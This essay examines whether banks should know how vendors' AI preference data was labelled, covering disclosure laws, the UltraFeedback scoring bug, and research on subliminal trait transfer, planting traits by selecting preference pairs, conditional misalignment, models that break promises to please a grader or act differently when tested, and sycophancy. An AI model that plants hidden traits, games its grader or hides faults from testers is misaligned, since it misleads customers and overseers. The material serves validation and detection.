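For conventional models, this view has support in the federal guidance. In SR 26-2's section on vendor products, the Federal Reserve and OCC describe sound practice as understanding a vendor's model, including its "conceptual soundness, design, development data, and performance". They accept that a bank may know less about a model it bought than about one it built, because the vendor may withhold its code, data or methods. They add that the guidance's principles still apply, and that bank staff or outside parties can do the validation.

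The agencies do not explain how a bank should understand development data that the vendor withholds. A bank can tolerate this gap when it buys a credit score, because it can compare the scores with its own borrowers' defaults. It has no similar record of outcomes for the customer assistant.

The agencies count data and parameter values, as well as complete models, as vendor products. By analogy, if a bank bought a file of preference pairs to finetune its assistant, the file would be a vendor product, and the bank ought to understand where it came from.

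Validators had a stronger argument for requesting evidence from vendors under the 2011 guidance than they have now. That guidance included requirements to obtain developmental evidence from vendors and to plan for disruptions in their service, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The law firm describes the new text as taking "a lighter touch". "Requirements" is a strong word for guidance that was never binding, but a validator in 2025 could tell a vendor that the bank's supervisors expected the evidence. Many more banks are now buying models whose training they cannot see.

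### Who wants evidence from developers, and how much

Several sources support relying on developers' evidence, though not all of them would call it their main position. Breeden, the Bank Policy Institute and the Financial Stability Board all favour getting some form of documentation or assurance from vendors, but a bank could receive everything they suggest without seeing any preference pairs.

Whether that would be enough depends on what the bank wants to know. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between documentation of training data and access to it. Documentation describes the dataset and its supply chain, including who collected and labelled the data. Access can mean checking whether a given document is in the data, or seeing some or all of the data. Documentation is enough to learn what a developer did to improve quality. But an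 auditor who wants to judge how well the data represents a group of customers needs a large enough random sample or the full dataset, and current disclosure rules often don't require either.

The distinction between documentation and preference pairs matters for the customer who is two payments behind. The bank could learn from documentation that a particular model chose between the answers and that its instructions favoured helpfulness, but it would need the pairs to see which answer the model chose when a customer proposed emptying a retirement account.

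Shen and colleagues also warn that a representative dataset is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model, because developers can give some examples more weight than others during training. So a bank would still have to test its assistant even if it had read every preference pair.

### What the law makes developers publish

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, for which the European Commission issued a template in July 2025. In the section on synthetic data, the Commission asks whether developers trained the model on AI-generated data that they made or commissioned, and which general-purpose models on the market produced that data. A judge model's labels could fall under this question, although a developer might read it as covering only generated text. The template has no field for the judge's criteria or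 error rate.

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022. The statute (text published by Counsel Stack) gave developers until January 1, 2026 to post documentation of their data on their websites. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the documentation must cover details including the types, labels and counts of data, any cleaning or modification and its purpose, and the use of synthetic data. The information on labels could help a validator, but the law requires a "high-level summary" and, as PYMNTS points out, does not define how detailed it must be. A developer could plausibly meet the synthetic data requirement by confirming that it uses some.

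The two laws differ more in enforcement. The European Commission has been able to fine developers over their summaries since August 2026, and Shen and colleagues put the maximum for breaches of the Act's transparency provisions at 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect cases to come under California's general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A private party could sue only after losing money because of the missing disclosure, and could not collect those penalties. A bank that chose the wrong base model because of a vague summary would find it very hard to prove that the summary caused its loss.

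Developers also have reasons to stay vague. A detailed account of training data can help a copyright holder or a privacy regulator build a case, so a developer may prefer to risk a small penalty for vagueness. OpenAI's terms of use also forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, although it is unclear how far courts would enforce such terms. A developer that used a competitor's model as the judge for its preference labels might therefore prefer not to name it, but the judge's name is among the first things a validator would ask for.

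### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs. One sentence concerns synthetic data: "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." OpenAI mentions information from "human trainers" but doesn't explain what they do. It refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, for more information. According to Goodwin (2026), the summary touches on all twelve categories in the statute. However, it does not tell a validator who or what decided which answers were good.

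Anthropic published a longer document. According to Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, it lists four types of training data: text, images, "human preference data", and safety and adversarial data. In a separate notice on model training, Anthropic describes human reviewers who evaluate the quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy of several model responses to a prompt.

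Claude also ranks responses, according to Anthropic's January 2026 statement, though a bank that read only the two documents above might conclude that only people label Claude's preference data. A developer can use both kinds of label, but the bank would need to know the share of each, which Anthropic does not disclose.

The table compares these statements with UltraFeedback, an openly published dataset of machine-scored answers.

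| What a validator would ask | OpenAI's California summary | Anthropic's statements | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the answers? | Not named | The model in training | A pool of open and proprietary models |
| Who or what judged them? | Not given | Human reviewers, and Claude in an unnamed version | GPT-4 |
| By what criteria? | Not given | Quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy, plus a published statement of values | Helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following |
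| What share of labels came from a machine? | Not given | Not given | All of them |
| How often were the labels wrong? | Not given | Not given | Outsiders found about 2,000 wrong scores |

Johnston thinks Anthropic's document falls short of the statute, and some of the examples are persuasive. The document describes Anthropic's datasets as containing "billions of tokens", but Olmo 3 alone learned from trillions. It also refers readers to each model's system card for the period when Anthropic collected public data, but Johnston could not find that period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's newest public model. An AI detector classified the whole document as machine-written. Detectors can be wrong, and machine-written text can be accurate, but a bank relying on a disclosure should ask who at the developer checked it. Johnston still thinks Anthropic's disclosure may be the best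 among its peers.

Google also published its documentation by the January deadline, according to Mondaq, while xAI sued to block the law. Better statements may not follow soon, since Goodwin reports that many smaller developers were waiting to see what the large ones published and will probably model their own disclosures on it. The writing-tool company QuillBot goes slightly further than OpenAI by disclosing, in *How was your training data acquired*, that its synthetic data came from both its own models and other companies' models, though it names none of them.

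### Developers who publish more than they have to

Developers have revealed far more in voluntary technical reports, such as those on Nvidia's models and Olmo 3, than in these legal statements. Nvidia and the Allen Institute for AI want other developers to build on their models, so they have a reason to explain how they made the models. A company that sells access to a closed model has less to gain from explaining its methods.

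Apertus may be the most interesting open model for a European bank. The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released it in 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, and published its training data and code. Its developers also relied on machine judgements to tune its behaviour. A reward model scored answers on ordinary topics, and a language model scored answers on contested topics against a written charter of Swiss values. A validator could therefore read and challenge the charter's criteria. It is unclear whether any Swiss bank uses Apertus to talk to customers, and a charter written for political and social controversies is unlikely to determine when an assistant should refer a customer to a debt adviser.

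Open data also lets a bank see how little of it resembles the bank's own work. Djuhera and colleagues sorted the prompts in four open preference datasets by task. Requests for information made up 49% of UltraFeedback, while planning, brainstorming, role play and editing each made up only 2–6% of any dataset. A conversation with a customer in arrears is partly a request for information and partly planning, so a model may have learned more from the labels about providing information than about planning.

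Some open datasets omit information a validator would want about how their labels were produced. Djuhera and colleagues found that several record only which answer was preferred, without scores.

### The wrong scores in UltraFeedback

UltraFeedback contains about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from different models. GPT-4 scored every answer and wrote a short critique of it. To turn the scores into pairs, developers marked the highest-scoring answer as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected, according to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026). They used the pairs to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model.

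In November 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes software for reviewing data, sorted the chosen answers by score and began reading from the highest. Many answers with a perfect score of 10 came with scathing critiques in which GPT-4 explained at length why the answer was useless.

The cause was apparently a bug in how the dataset's makers handled the scores. In *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, a bug report, dvsrepo (2023) of the Argilla team explains that answers with the lowest scores, 1 or less, ended up with high ones, often 10. GPT-4's judgement of these answers was therefore sound, and the error came afterwards. A bank could not have found this fault by testing GPT-4 as a judge.

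One critique discussed in the report concerns a prompt that asked a model to act as a customer service chatbot for Wells Fargo, collect the customer's details and start a conversation. The model returned nothing. GPT-4 criticised it for this, yet the record seems to have been among those with a score of 10. Since the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, training on that record would have rewarded an empty response.

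The team first found hundreds of such records by reading, then traced the problem to about 2,000, or roughly 3% of the prompts. One filter looked for records with a score of 10 and a negative critique, using a small language model to rate how positive each critique was, and returned about 1,800. The model rated the Wells Fargo critique 99% positive, probably because GPT-4 had phrased its advice politely. The team noticed the mistake only by reading the text.

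Zephyr is the clearest case of a model trained on the wrong scores. Argilla also names Tulu, from the Allen Institute for AI, as a model built with UltraFeedback. But a developer who used the dataset's separate ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following would have avoided the bug.

Argilla did exactly that. It averaged the four ratings, made new pairs and trained a model called Notus that differed from Zephyr only in its preference data. The chosen answer changed in about half of the pairs, mostly because the ratings and the overall scores favoured different answers, since the bug affected far fewer records. The two models performed almost equally well on general chat tests:

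| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Notus-7B-v1 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (score out of 10) | 7.34 | 7.30 |
| AlpacaEval (win rate) | 90.60% | 91.42% |
| Average of seven academic benchmarks | 52.15 | 52.89 |

These results give some support to validating only the use. If replacing half the chosen answers barely changes the scores, a few thousand bad ones may do little harm to a model overall. However, the tests average over many subjects, and neither developer tested how the models handled an instruction like the Wells Fargo one. The comparison also changed the whole scoring method, so it cannot isolate the effect of the bug. I doubt a general chat score would reveal a fault in 3% of the labels, and a bank should not rely on one to do so.

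Argilla could find the bug because UltraFeedback's makers had published the critiques along with the scores. Its staff reported the problem on the dataset's public page and told the team behind Zephyr, which Argilla says ran an extra experiment to check the new pairs. Outside researchers at the Allen Institute for AI found a second problem. UltraFeedback contained prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of factual accuracy, so models trained on it had already seen some of the test. With a closed dataset, the developer's own staff would have had to find both problems, and the bank would have had to trust them to report what they found.

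Developers still use UltraFeedback. *MAPES* (November 2026) describes removing pairs with missing ratings and pairs whose chosen answer had the lower score. Its appendix describes the filtering twice, with 36,000 pairs remaining in one account and 43,080 in the other. The two accounts give slightly different rules, which may explain the gap, but a validator would want one set of rules and one count.

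### Contracts and audits

A contract can give a bank rights that AB 2013 does not. The vendor could promise a description of its preference data, access to a sample, and notice when it changes the model, and the bank could seek damages if the description was false. But a vendor with thousands of business customers has little reason to negotiate with a mid-sized bank over judge instructions, and may offer only its standard terms.

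Canadian banks will soon have more reason to negotiate terms with their vendors. Barry Sookman's *OSFI E-23 Guideline and Its Impact on Financial Institutions* describes the guideline as further complicating contracts already shaped by privacy law and third-party risk rules. If many banks ask for the same terms, a vendor may find it easier to prepare one answer for all of them.

An independent audit would suit that arrangement. One auditor could examine the preference file under a confidentiality agreement and report to every bank that uses the model. Banks already rely on such reports about vendors' security controls. The vendor would probably pay, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient, so banks should have a say in what the auditor checks.

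The history of food labels, which inspired the proposals for "nutritional labels" for data, suggests that labels are often inaccurate without such checks. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration tested random samples of food in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency and the Department of Agriculture later stopped verifying labels by random sampling. A standard data label would make developers' claims easier to compare, but someone would still have to verify them.

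### A minimum provenance record

The most useful thing a bank could request is a short record that the bank or an auditor can test against a sample of pairs. UltraFeedback is a good guide to what the record should contain, because the judge's name and criteria alone would not have revealed the bug in that dataset.

| What the developer records | How a bank or auditor could check it |
|---|---|
| Source of the prompts, with counts by topic | Sort a sample by topic and compare the shares |
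| Model and version that wrote each answer | Look for signs of another model, such as an answer that names a different developer |
| Judge's name, version, exact instructions and number of runs | Run the judge again on sampled pairs and count the choices that change |
| Judge's original score and explanation | Read the explanation beside the score |
| Every later conversion and filter, with counts before and after | Work out the final label again from the original score |
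| Share of labels from people, judge models and fixed rules | Count each kind in the sample |
| Error rate by topic, and how the developer measured it | Have the bank's specialists relabel sampled pairs without seeing the original choice |

A developer that keeps ordinary logs should already have most of this information. The main exception is the error rate, since measuring it takes trained people. If some prompts come from real users, the developer would also have to remove personal details or show the pairs only to the auditor.

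A small sample can catch a common fault. About 3% of UltraFeedback's records had the wrong score, so a random sample of 100 would have had roughly a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A reader who compared the critiques with the scores would probably have noticed the error within a day.

A random sample is likely to miss rare topics. If 50 pairs in a file of 260,000 concern missed payments, a sample of 400 has only about a 7% chance of including any of them. The bank should therefore give the developer a list of topics to search for, and the bank's hardship specialists should read everything the search finds. If the search finds nothing on missed payments, the bank learns that the model's manner with customers in arrears comes from labels about other subjects.

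Relabelling a sample can also show whose standards the labels reflect. *Helpful or Safe?* reports scoring 500 random UltraFeedback pairs with three independent reward models. Two general-purpose models agreed with the recorded choice in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a third, trained on safety data, agreed in only 45.2%. This suggests that a dataset can look reasonably accurate by one standard and no better than chance by another. Many of the pairs probably raised no safety question, so the low figure does not mean that the chosen answers were unsafe. A bank's specialists, who care about whether a customer can afford to follow the advice, might disagree with the labels in other ways.

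A developer could cheat by supplying only its best pairs. To prevent this, it could first give the auditor a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The auditor could then choose records at random. This would show that the sample came from the file, but not that the developer trained the model on that file. Shen and colleagues describe statistical methods that help test whether a model learned from particular data. Proving that the developer left nothing out is much harder, and a bank would have to rely on the contract for that.

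None of this shows that the provenance record would improve a bank's decisions, and people who would validate only the model's use doubt that it would. A fairly simple trial could settle whether it helps validators find faults. Several teams of validators would write tests for the same assistant. Half the teams would study the record, while the others spent that time writing more tests. Hardship specialists, unaware of which team wrote which test, would then count the serious faults each team found. If the teams with the record found more, banks would have a strong argument to take to vendors; otherwise, a bank could reasonably spend its money on testing. Banks could run the trial without waiting for a vendor's permission by using an assistant built on Olmo 3, whose developers have published the preference data.

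## Whether machine-generated preferences cause faults that testing in use misses

Knowing who or what labelled a model's preference data helps a bank only if the labels can cause faults that the bank's own tests miss. If hardship specialists could find every fault the labels caused by questioning the assistant, the bank could fix or reject it without knowing anything about the labels. Validating only the use is incomplete if some faults stay hidden. Researchers have produced hidden faults in several ways, but they nearly always planted them on purpose and seldom used preference pairs. Their experiments are therefore better evidence that hidden faults are possible than that they are common.

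### A preference for cats, passed on through numbers

Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data that has no apparent connection with the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. The researchers give one model, the teacher, an instruction saying that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
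2. They discard any answer that contains something other than numbers and separators.
3. They finetune a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

Students often name the cat more than they did before training, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) used about 25,800 lists. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they updated all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they trained only a low-rank adapter, a very small add-on to the weights. Adapters are a cheap and common way to finetune a model, so a bank that customises its assistant may well use one.

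Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of adapters, because it disappeared when they trained all the weights, but Feng and colleagues found that it returned strongly with 500,000 lists. The effect is still unreliable. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when the teacher's trait came from an instruction.

The effect can also depend on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, a student named the wolf in about 50% of answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, and in about 13% when it had none. A bank's system prompt could hide a trait in the same way, and a later change to the prompt could reveal it.

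Part of the signal can come from how often the teacher uses each number. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. This preserved 40–92% of the effect in small Pythia research models, but only 5–36% in four OLMo models.

No reviewer reading such lists would connect a slight excess of some numbers with cats. The researchers easily detected the trait by testing the student, because they knew to ask about animals. A validator would therefore find subliminal learning at least as hard to detect by reading the data as by testing the assistant.

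### What a shared starting model means for self-generated data

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found a preference for owls passed between models that shared a starting model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The proposed explanation is that when a student and teacher model start from identical weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's output on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's moved, so the student can also pick up the teacher's other traits.

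Tang and colleagues tested how much of their starting point the two models need to share. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

| Teacher and student | Students with a stronger preference than any control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
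| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared start therefore makes the effect much stronger, but it is not necessary. The models in this experiment were tiny by current standards, and the figures could differ for a commercial model.

Self-generated preference data, such as the labels from Nvidia's judge for Nemotron 3 Ultra, meets the condition by definition. But the judge must also differ from the student to have a new trait to pass on. A model that labels its own answers without special instructions is more likely to strengthen a tendency it already has. One interpretation, in lecture notes from MIT, is that subliminal effects in general amplify latent tendencies instead of adding new information. Finetuning a judge or giving it written principles could make it differ from the student in ways nobody intended.

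Human labellers share no weights with any model, so their tastes cannot pass into a model by this route. A validator therefore has reason to ask which starting model the judge came from, as well as the judge's name and version.

### Hidden traits in preference labels

A number list gives the student far more information than a preference label does. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) tested whether labels alone are enough to pass on a trait. A student with no planted trait wrote five lists of numbers for each prompt. A judge, a separate copy of the same model, was told in its instructions that it loved a particular animal. The researchers measured how much more probable each list became under those instructions than under neutral ones. They marked the list with the largest increase as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected, then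 trained the student on the pairs with DPO.

A second student was trained with the labels reversed. The student with the normal labels gave the target animal a higher probability than the second student did on 82% of questions for the cat and 96% for the lion, but only 52% for the panda.

The researchers read this judge's internal probabilities, so it never had to state a choice. When they had it read two lists and say which it preferred, as an ordinary judge model does, the same comparison gave 0% for the cat, 12% for the lion and 34% for the panda, so preferences mostly moved the wrong way. A judge with the trait trained into its weights did better for the lion but not for the cat. Most of the preference data that a bank's vendor uses probably comes from ordinary judges, and these results are weak evidence of a hidden channel in such data.

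After a second round of judging and training, the difference between the two students grew when they imitated the preferred lists but shrank when they learned by DPO. Training a model on its own labels for several rounds therefore does not necessarily strengthen a hidden trait.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) found a similar effect when a judge's scores drove reinforcement learning. The student models wrote invented syllables or numbers, and a judge model that favoured one animal scored each attempt by how much probability it assigned to the text. Kim and Choi established transfer in 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, judge, material and animals. The shifts were small, on the order of a 7% change in the relative likelihood of two animal names. They detected no transfer from judges in another model family. They also found that a judge's preference for rude,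 harsh or persuasive answers could carry over to the student's answers, which would matter more to a bank than a preference for an animal.

A developer can also plant a trait without changing any label, by choosing which pairs to keep. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give every pair in an existing preference dataset a score:

$$w = \left[\ln \pi(A \mid x, s) - \ln \pi(B \mid x, s)\right] - \left[\ln \pi(A \mid x) - \ln \pi(B \mid x)\right]$$

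Here x is the prompt, A is the chosen answer, B is the rejected one, and s is a hidden instruction, such as to reply in Spanish. A model gives A probability π(A | x, s) with the instruction and π(A | x) without it. Suppose the log probabilities of A and B are −40 and −42 without the instruction, a gap of 2, and −39 and −42.5 with it, a gap of 3.5. The pair's score is the difference between the gaps, 1.5, so the instruction makes the model favour the chosen answer more.

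The researchers keep only the highest-scoring pairs. Each pair hints only very faintly at the hidden instruction, but the effect of thousands adds up. In one test, the original dataset contained no Spanish, yet a model trained on the selected pairs replied in Spanish. The method also works when the model that selects the pairs and the model trained on them belong to different families.

Human labels do not protect against this kind of selection. Feng and colleagues got the effect with pairs from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where people vote on the answers. They also found that the effect of the same pairs can depend heavily on β, a training setting in the DPO formula. With a different dataset, a β of 0.02 produced almost no preference for owls, while raising β from 0.04 to 0.16 strengthened the preference. A higher β keeps the model closer to its starting point, so developers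 would normally consider it the cautious choice.

Other ways of keeping a model close to its starting point may help. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that penalizing changes in the model's output early in training, then relaxing the penalty, substantially reduced the transfer of traits. It also reports that traits could spike and then reverse during training, and that finetuning could shift a model's preferences even when nobody had planted a trait. A validator would therefore learn little from a vendor's general assurance that it limited how much training could change the model.

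*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes software that searches for an instruction that would account for a preference dataset, and recovers prompts that reflect the trait planted in the data. An auditor with access to the vendor's preference pairs might use such software to give the bank a list of traits to test for. It worked on datasets that researchers had selected to carry one strong trait, so it may do less well on an ordinary file with many weak ones.

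### Narrow training with broad effects

Training on one kind of bad answer can change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw. They then asked it general questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful or malicious answers 20% of the time, compared with 0% before finetuning. For GPT-4.1, a newer model, the rate was about 50%.

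The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code did not cause it, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes, at least on the original test questions. The apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter as well as their content.

Training on bad financial advice has the same effect. Betley and colleagues cite work in which training on narrow sets of bad advice, one of them about risky investments, led to harmful answers up to 40% of the time. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives examples of such data, including advice to put emergency savings into volatile assets. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), training on wrong answers about personal finance also caused broad misalignment, and across subjects, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong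 ones. A labeller without financial training is also more likely to mark subtly wrong advice as good than obviously wrong advice.

The models in these experiments learned by imitating answers. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, used preference pairs instead. They made 1,000 pairs about either medicine or finance, marked the harmful answer as chosen in every pair, and trained several models on them. Before finetuning, an openly available reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 0% of new pairs from eight areas of advice. This rose to about 88% after finetuning on the medical pairs and over 95% after finetuning on the financial pairs.

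The change lowered the reward model's overall score on a standard benchmark only from 83.8 to about 79, still above the 77.9 of another well-regarded reward model that nobody had tampered with. A developer choosing one of the two as a judge by benchmark score would have picked the one that preferred harmful advice. Somebody who read a few dozen of its choices about debt would have seen the problem immediately, so a bank has good reason to ask which judge was used and run it on the bank's own questions.

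Even training on a harmless preference had side effects. Puri and Prakash trained the same reward model on medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the chosen one was more polite. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of new pairs. A bank that finetunes a reward model to favour a warmer tone should check whether the model still scores harmful advice lower.

Training a language model directly on the harmful pairs with DPO had a milder effect. None of 800 answers to general questions was misaligned. But both models tested became more likely to assign a harmful answer a higher probability than the alternative. The share of pairs in which this happened rose from 24.8% to 67–71% for a Llama model, and from 22.5% to about 30% for a Qwen model. For a bank, the absence of misaligned answers is mildly reassuring about small batches of bad pairs. A bad judge is more worrying,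 because it may label hundreds of thousands of pairs.

It is unclear whether machine-generated data makes broad misalignment more likely. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), finetuning on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause broad misalignment, but finetuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model wrote from the same content did. The difference in format may explain this result, since the web pages were not written as answers. Betley and colleagues note that incorrect human-written answers have also caused broad misalignment, along with a lot of incoherent output. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, the cause was the reversed labels, and a person who marked the same harmful answers as chosen would have produced the same file.

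### Faults that appear only in some contexts

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that ordinary tests can miss a fault, in *Conditional misalignment*. They finetuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions. When they changed a question about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

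The researchers got a larger effect with insecure code. When they mixed the code with four times as much harmless conversation, the trained models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the models were told to put their answers into a coding template, the rate rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour did not remove the problem. Developers normally mix data in this way and add safety training afterwards, so a real model could also pass its safety tests and still give misaligned answers to other prompts.

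Knowing the training data would help a validator find this fault. A validator who asked the recipe model 300 general questions would probably see nothing wrong, but one who knew about the fish recipes could ask 50 questions like the one about the fishing trip. If 8.7% of answers to such questions were misaligned, the validator would have about a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

Customers will rarely mention a cue that has nothing to do with banking, and the bank's tests will include cues about debt or savings anyway, so people who would validate only the use have a good reply where such cues are concerned. Their tests can still miss cues that customers or software supply but testers leave out. Betley and colleagues found that asking for an answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, raised the rate of misaligned answers from their insecure-code model. A bank's app might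 well request JSON from its assistant, while the bank's specialists test the assistant in an ordinary chat window. Testing the application exactly as customers will use it would close this gap without any information about the preference data.

A model can also learn a conditional rule from data that contains neither the cue nor the behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, a teacher model replied in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. A student model learned from the teacher's number lists, which contained no names or French, and then replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names. It learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. This training method is realistic, since Nvidia trained its released Super model on probabilities from specialist teachers, although the rule about names is artificial.

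Here too, the researchers planted the trait, and it passed between models built from the same starting model. A human labeller could not pass on a rule like this through lists of numbers, but labellers who consistently preferred colder answers for some customers could teach a model to treat those customers differently.

### Models that learn to please their grader

During reinforcement learning, a model may learn to do whatever it expects to score well, instead of what its developers want. The two are hard to tell apart when the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training.

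Researchers finetuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, describing a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who preferred honesty. They finetuned a second copy on documents with these preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. For a version of the model from late in training, the first copy broke the promise 87% of the time and the second 9%. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model's sensitivity to what the grader rewarded had grown during training.

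Højmark and colleagues cite signs of this tendency in models newer than o3, which is now several generations old. Safety training may reduce it. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

The risk for a bank is an assistant that behaves well only when it predicts that good behaviour will score well. Suppose the assistant's instructions mention that a quality team scores conversations by whether the customer's question was settled without a transfer to staff. The assistant might then keep a customer in arrears talking when it should have transferred them. The bank could test for this by changing the stated criterion and comparing the answers. Højmark and colleagues avoided this simpler method partly because some models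 behave differently when they detect a test.

These experiments used an automated scorer for coding tasks, not a judge of preferences, and did not compare it with human graders. The same pressure exists whenever training rewards a model for good scores, including scores from people. Machine grading may make the problem worse mainly because it is cheap enough to run millions of times, which gives a model far more chances to learn what the grader scores highly.

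### Faults in human labels

Collecting preferences from people instead of a machine would not remove most of these risks. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2024) found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistaken view instead of a correct answer. Reward models trained on human choices did the same. A customer who has decided to withdraw retirement savings may give a thumbs-up to an answer that supports the plan.

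People are also inconsistent, with 73–77% agreement between them on pairs of summaries. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) assumes that cognitive errors and social biases distort human labels but does not measure this. A bias shared by most labellers would be a systematic error that hiring more of the same labellers would not correct.

In comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues, machine labels did at least as well as human ones. This is good evidence against treating human labels as the safe default, but weaker evidence about hidden faults, because the evaluators compared answers to ordinary prompts. A model that misbehaved only in an unusual context could have scored just as well. The increase in sycophancy during Olmo 3's preference tuning is also limited evidence, because there is no version of Olmo 3 trained on human labels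 for the same pairs to show whether those labels would have caused a smaller increase.

### Misuse of customer funds and bias in lending

*Chat Bankman-Fried* (Biancotti et al., 2024) tested whether several language models, told to act as the chief executive of a financial firm, would use customers' assets to pay the firm's debts. Some models were much more likely to do so than others. The likelihood also depended on the expected profit, the attitude to risk the models were told to adopt and the regulation they faced, broadly as economic theory would predict.

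The test needed no information about training, which supports validating the use. Its results also depended on the scenario, so a bank that tried only the version with strict regulation might have approved a model that behaved badly in another version. The models tested are now out of date, so a bank should repeat the test on the model it intends to use. It could add the public harmful instructions from *FinSafetyBench* (2026), a newer bilingual set of tests for safety and compliance in financial scenarios.

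Bowen, Price and colleagues gave language models real mortgage applications and varied the applicant's stated race and credit score (*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting*, 2024). The models recommended rejecting Black applicants more often, and charging them higher interest rates, than otherwise identical white applicants. Telling the models to make unbiased decisions removed the gap in approvals and reduced the gap in interest rates.

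This bias could have come from the pretraining text, the preference labels or both, and the experiment was not designed to separate them. A bank can find the bias without knowing its source by changing one detail of an application and comparing the results. The same method would have exposed the French replies in *Beyond Owls* if the tester had tried women's names. Results from 2024 are weak evidence of the size of the gap in current models, and an instruction that worked on an older model may not work on a newer one.

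Preference tuning can also shift a model's advice without causing it to break any rule. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports that training models to follow ethical standards changed how much risk they took in economic tasks. A more cautious assistant might discourage a customer from withdrawing retirement savings, but also from making a reasonable investment. The bank could measure this shift by asking the old and new versions of a model the same savings question and comparing how much risk each recommends.

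### Comparing human and machine labels on bank tasks

Researchers could settle most of this by training separate copies of one model on human and machine labels for the same pairs of answers, then comparing the copies on bank tasks. Olmo 3 would be suitable because its developers have published the version from just before preference tuning. The researchers would take perhaps 20,000 prompts, several thousand of them about debts, fees and savings, and collect two answers to each. Trained bank staff, a judge from another model family and Olmo 3 itself would each label every pair. At three minutes a pair, the human labels would take about 1,000 hours, work that several banks could share.

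Two training runs can differ by chance, so the researchers would then train at least five models on each set of labels, all with identical settings. Hardship specialists would put every model through the bank's normal tests without knowing the source of its labels. A separate team, also unaware of the source, would spend much longer on each model, trying unusual topics, formats and wordings. The main result would be the number of serious faults that the longer search found and the normal tests missed.

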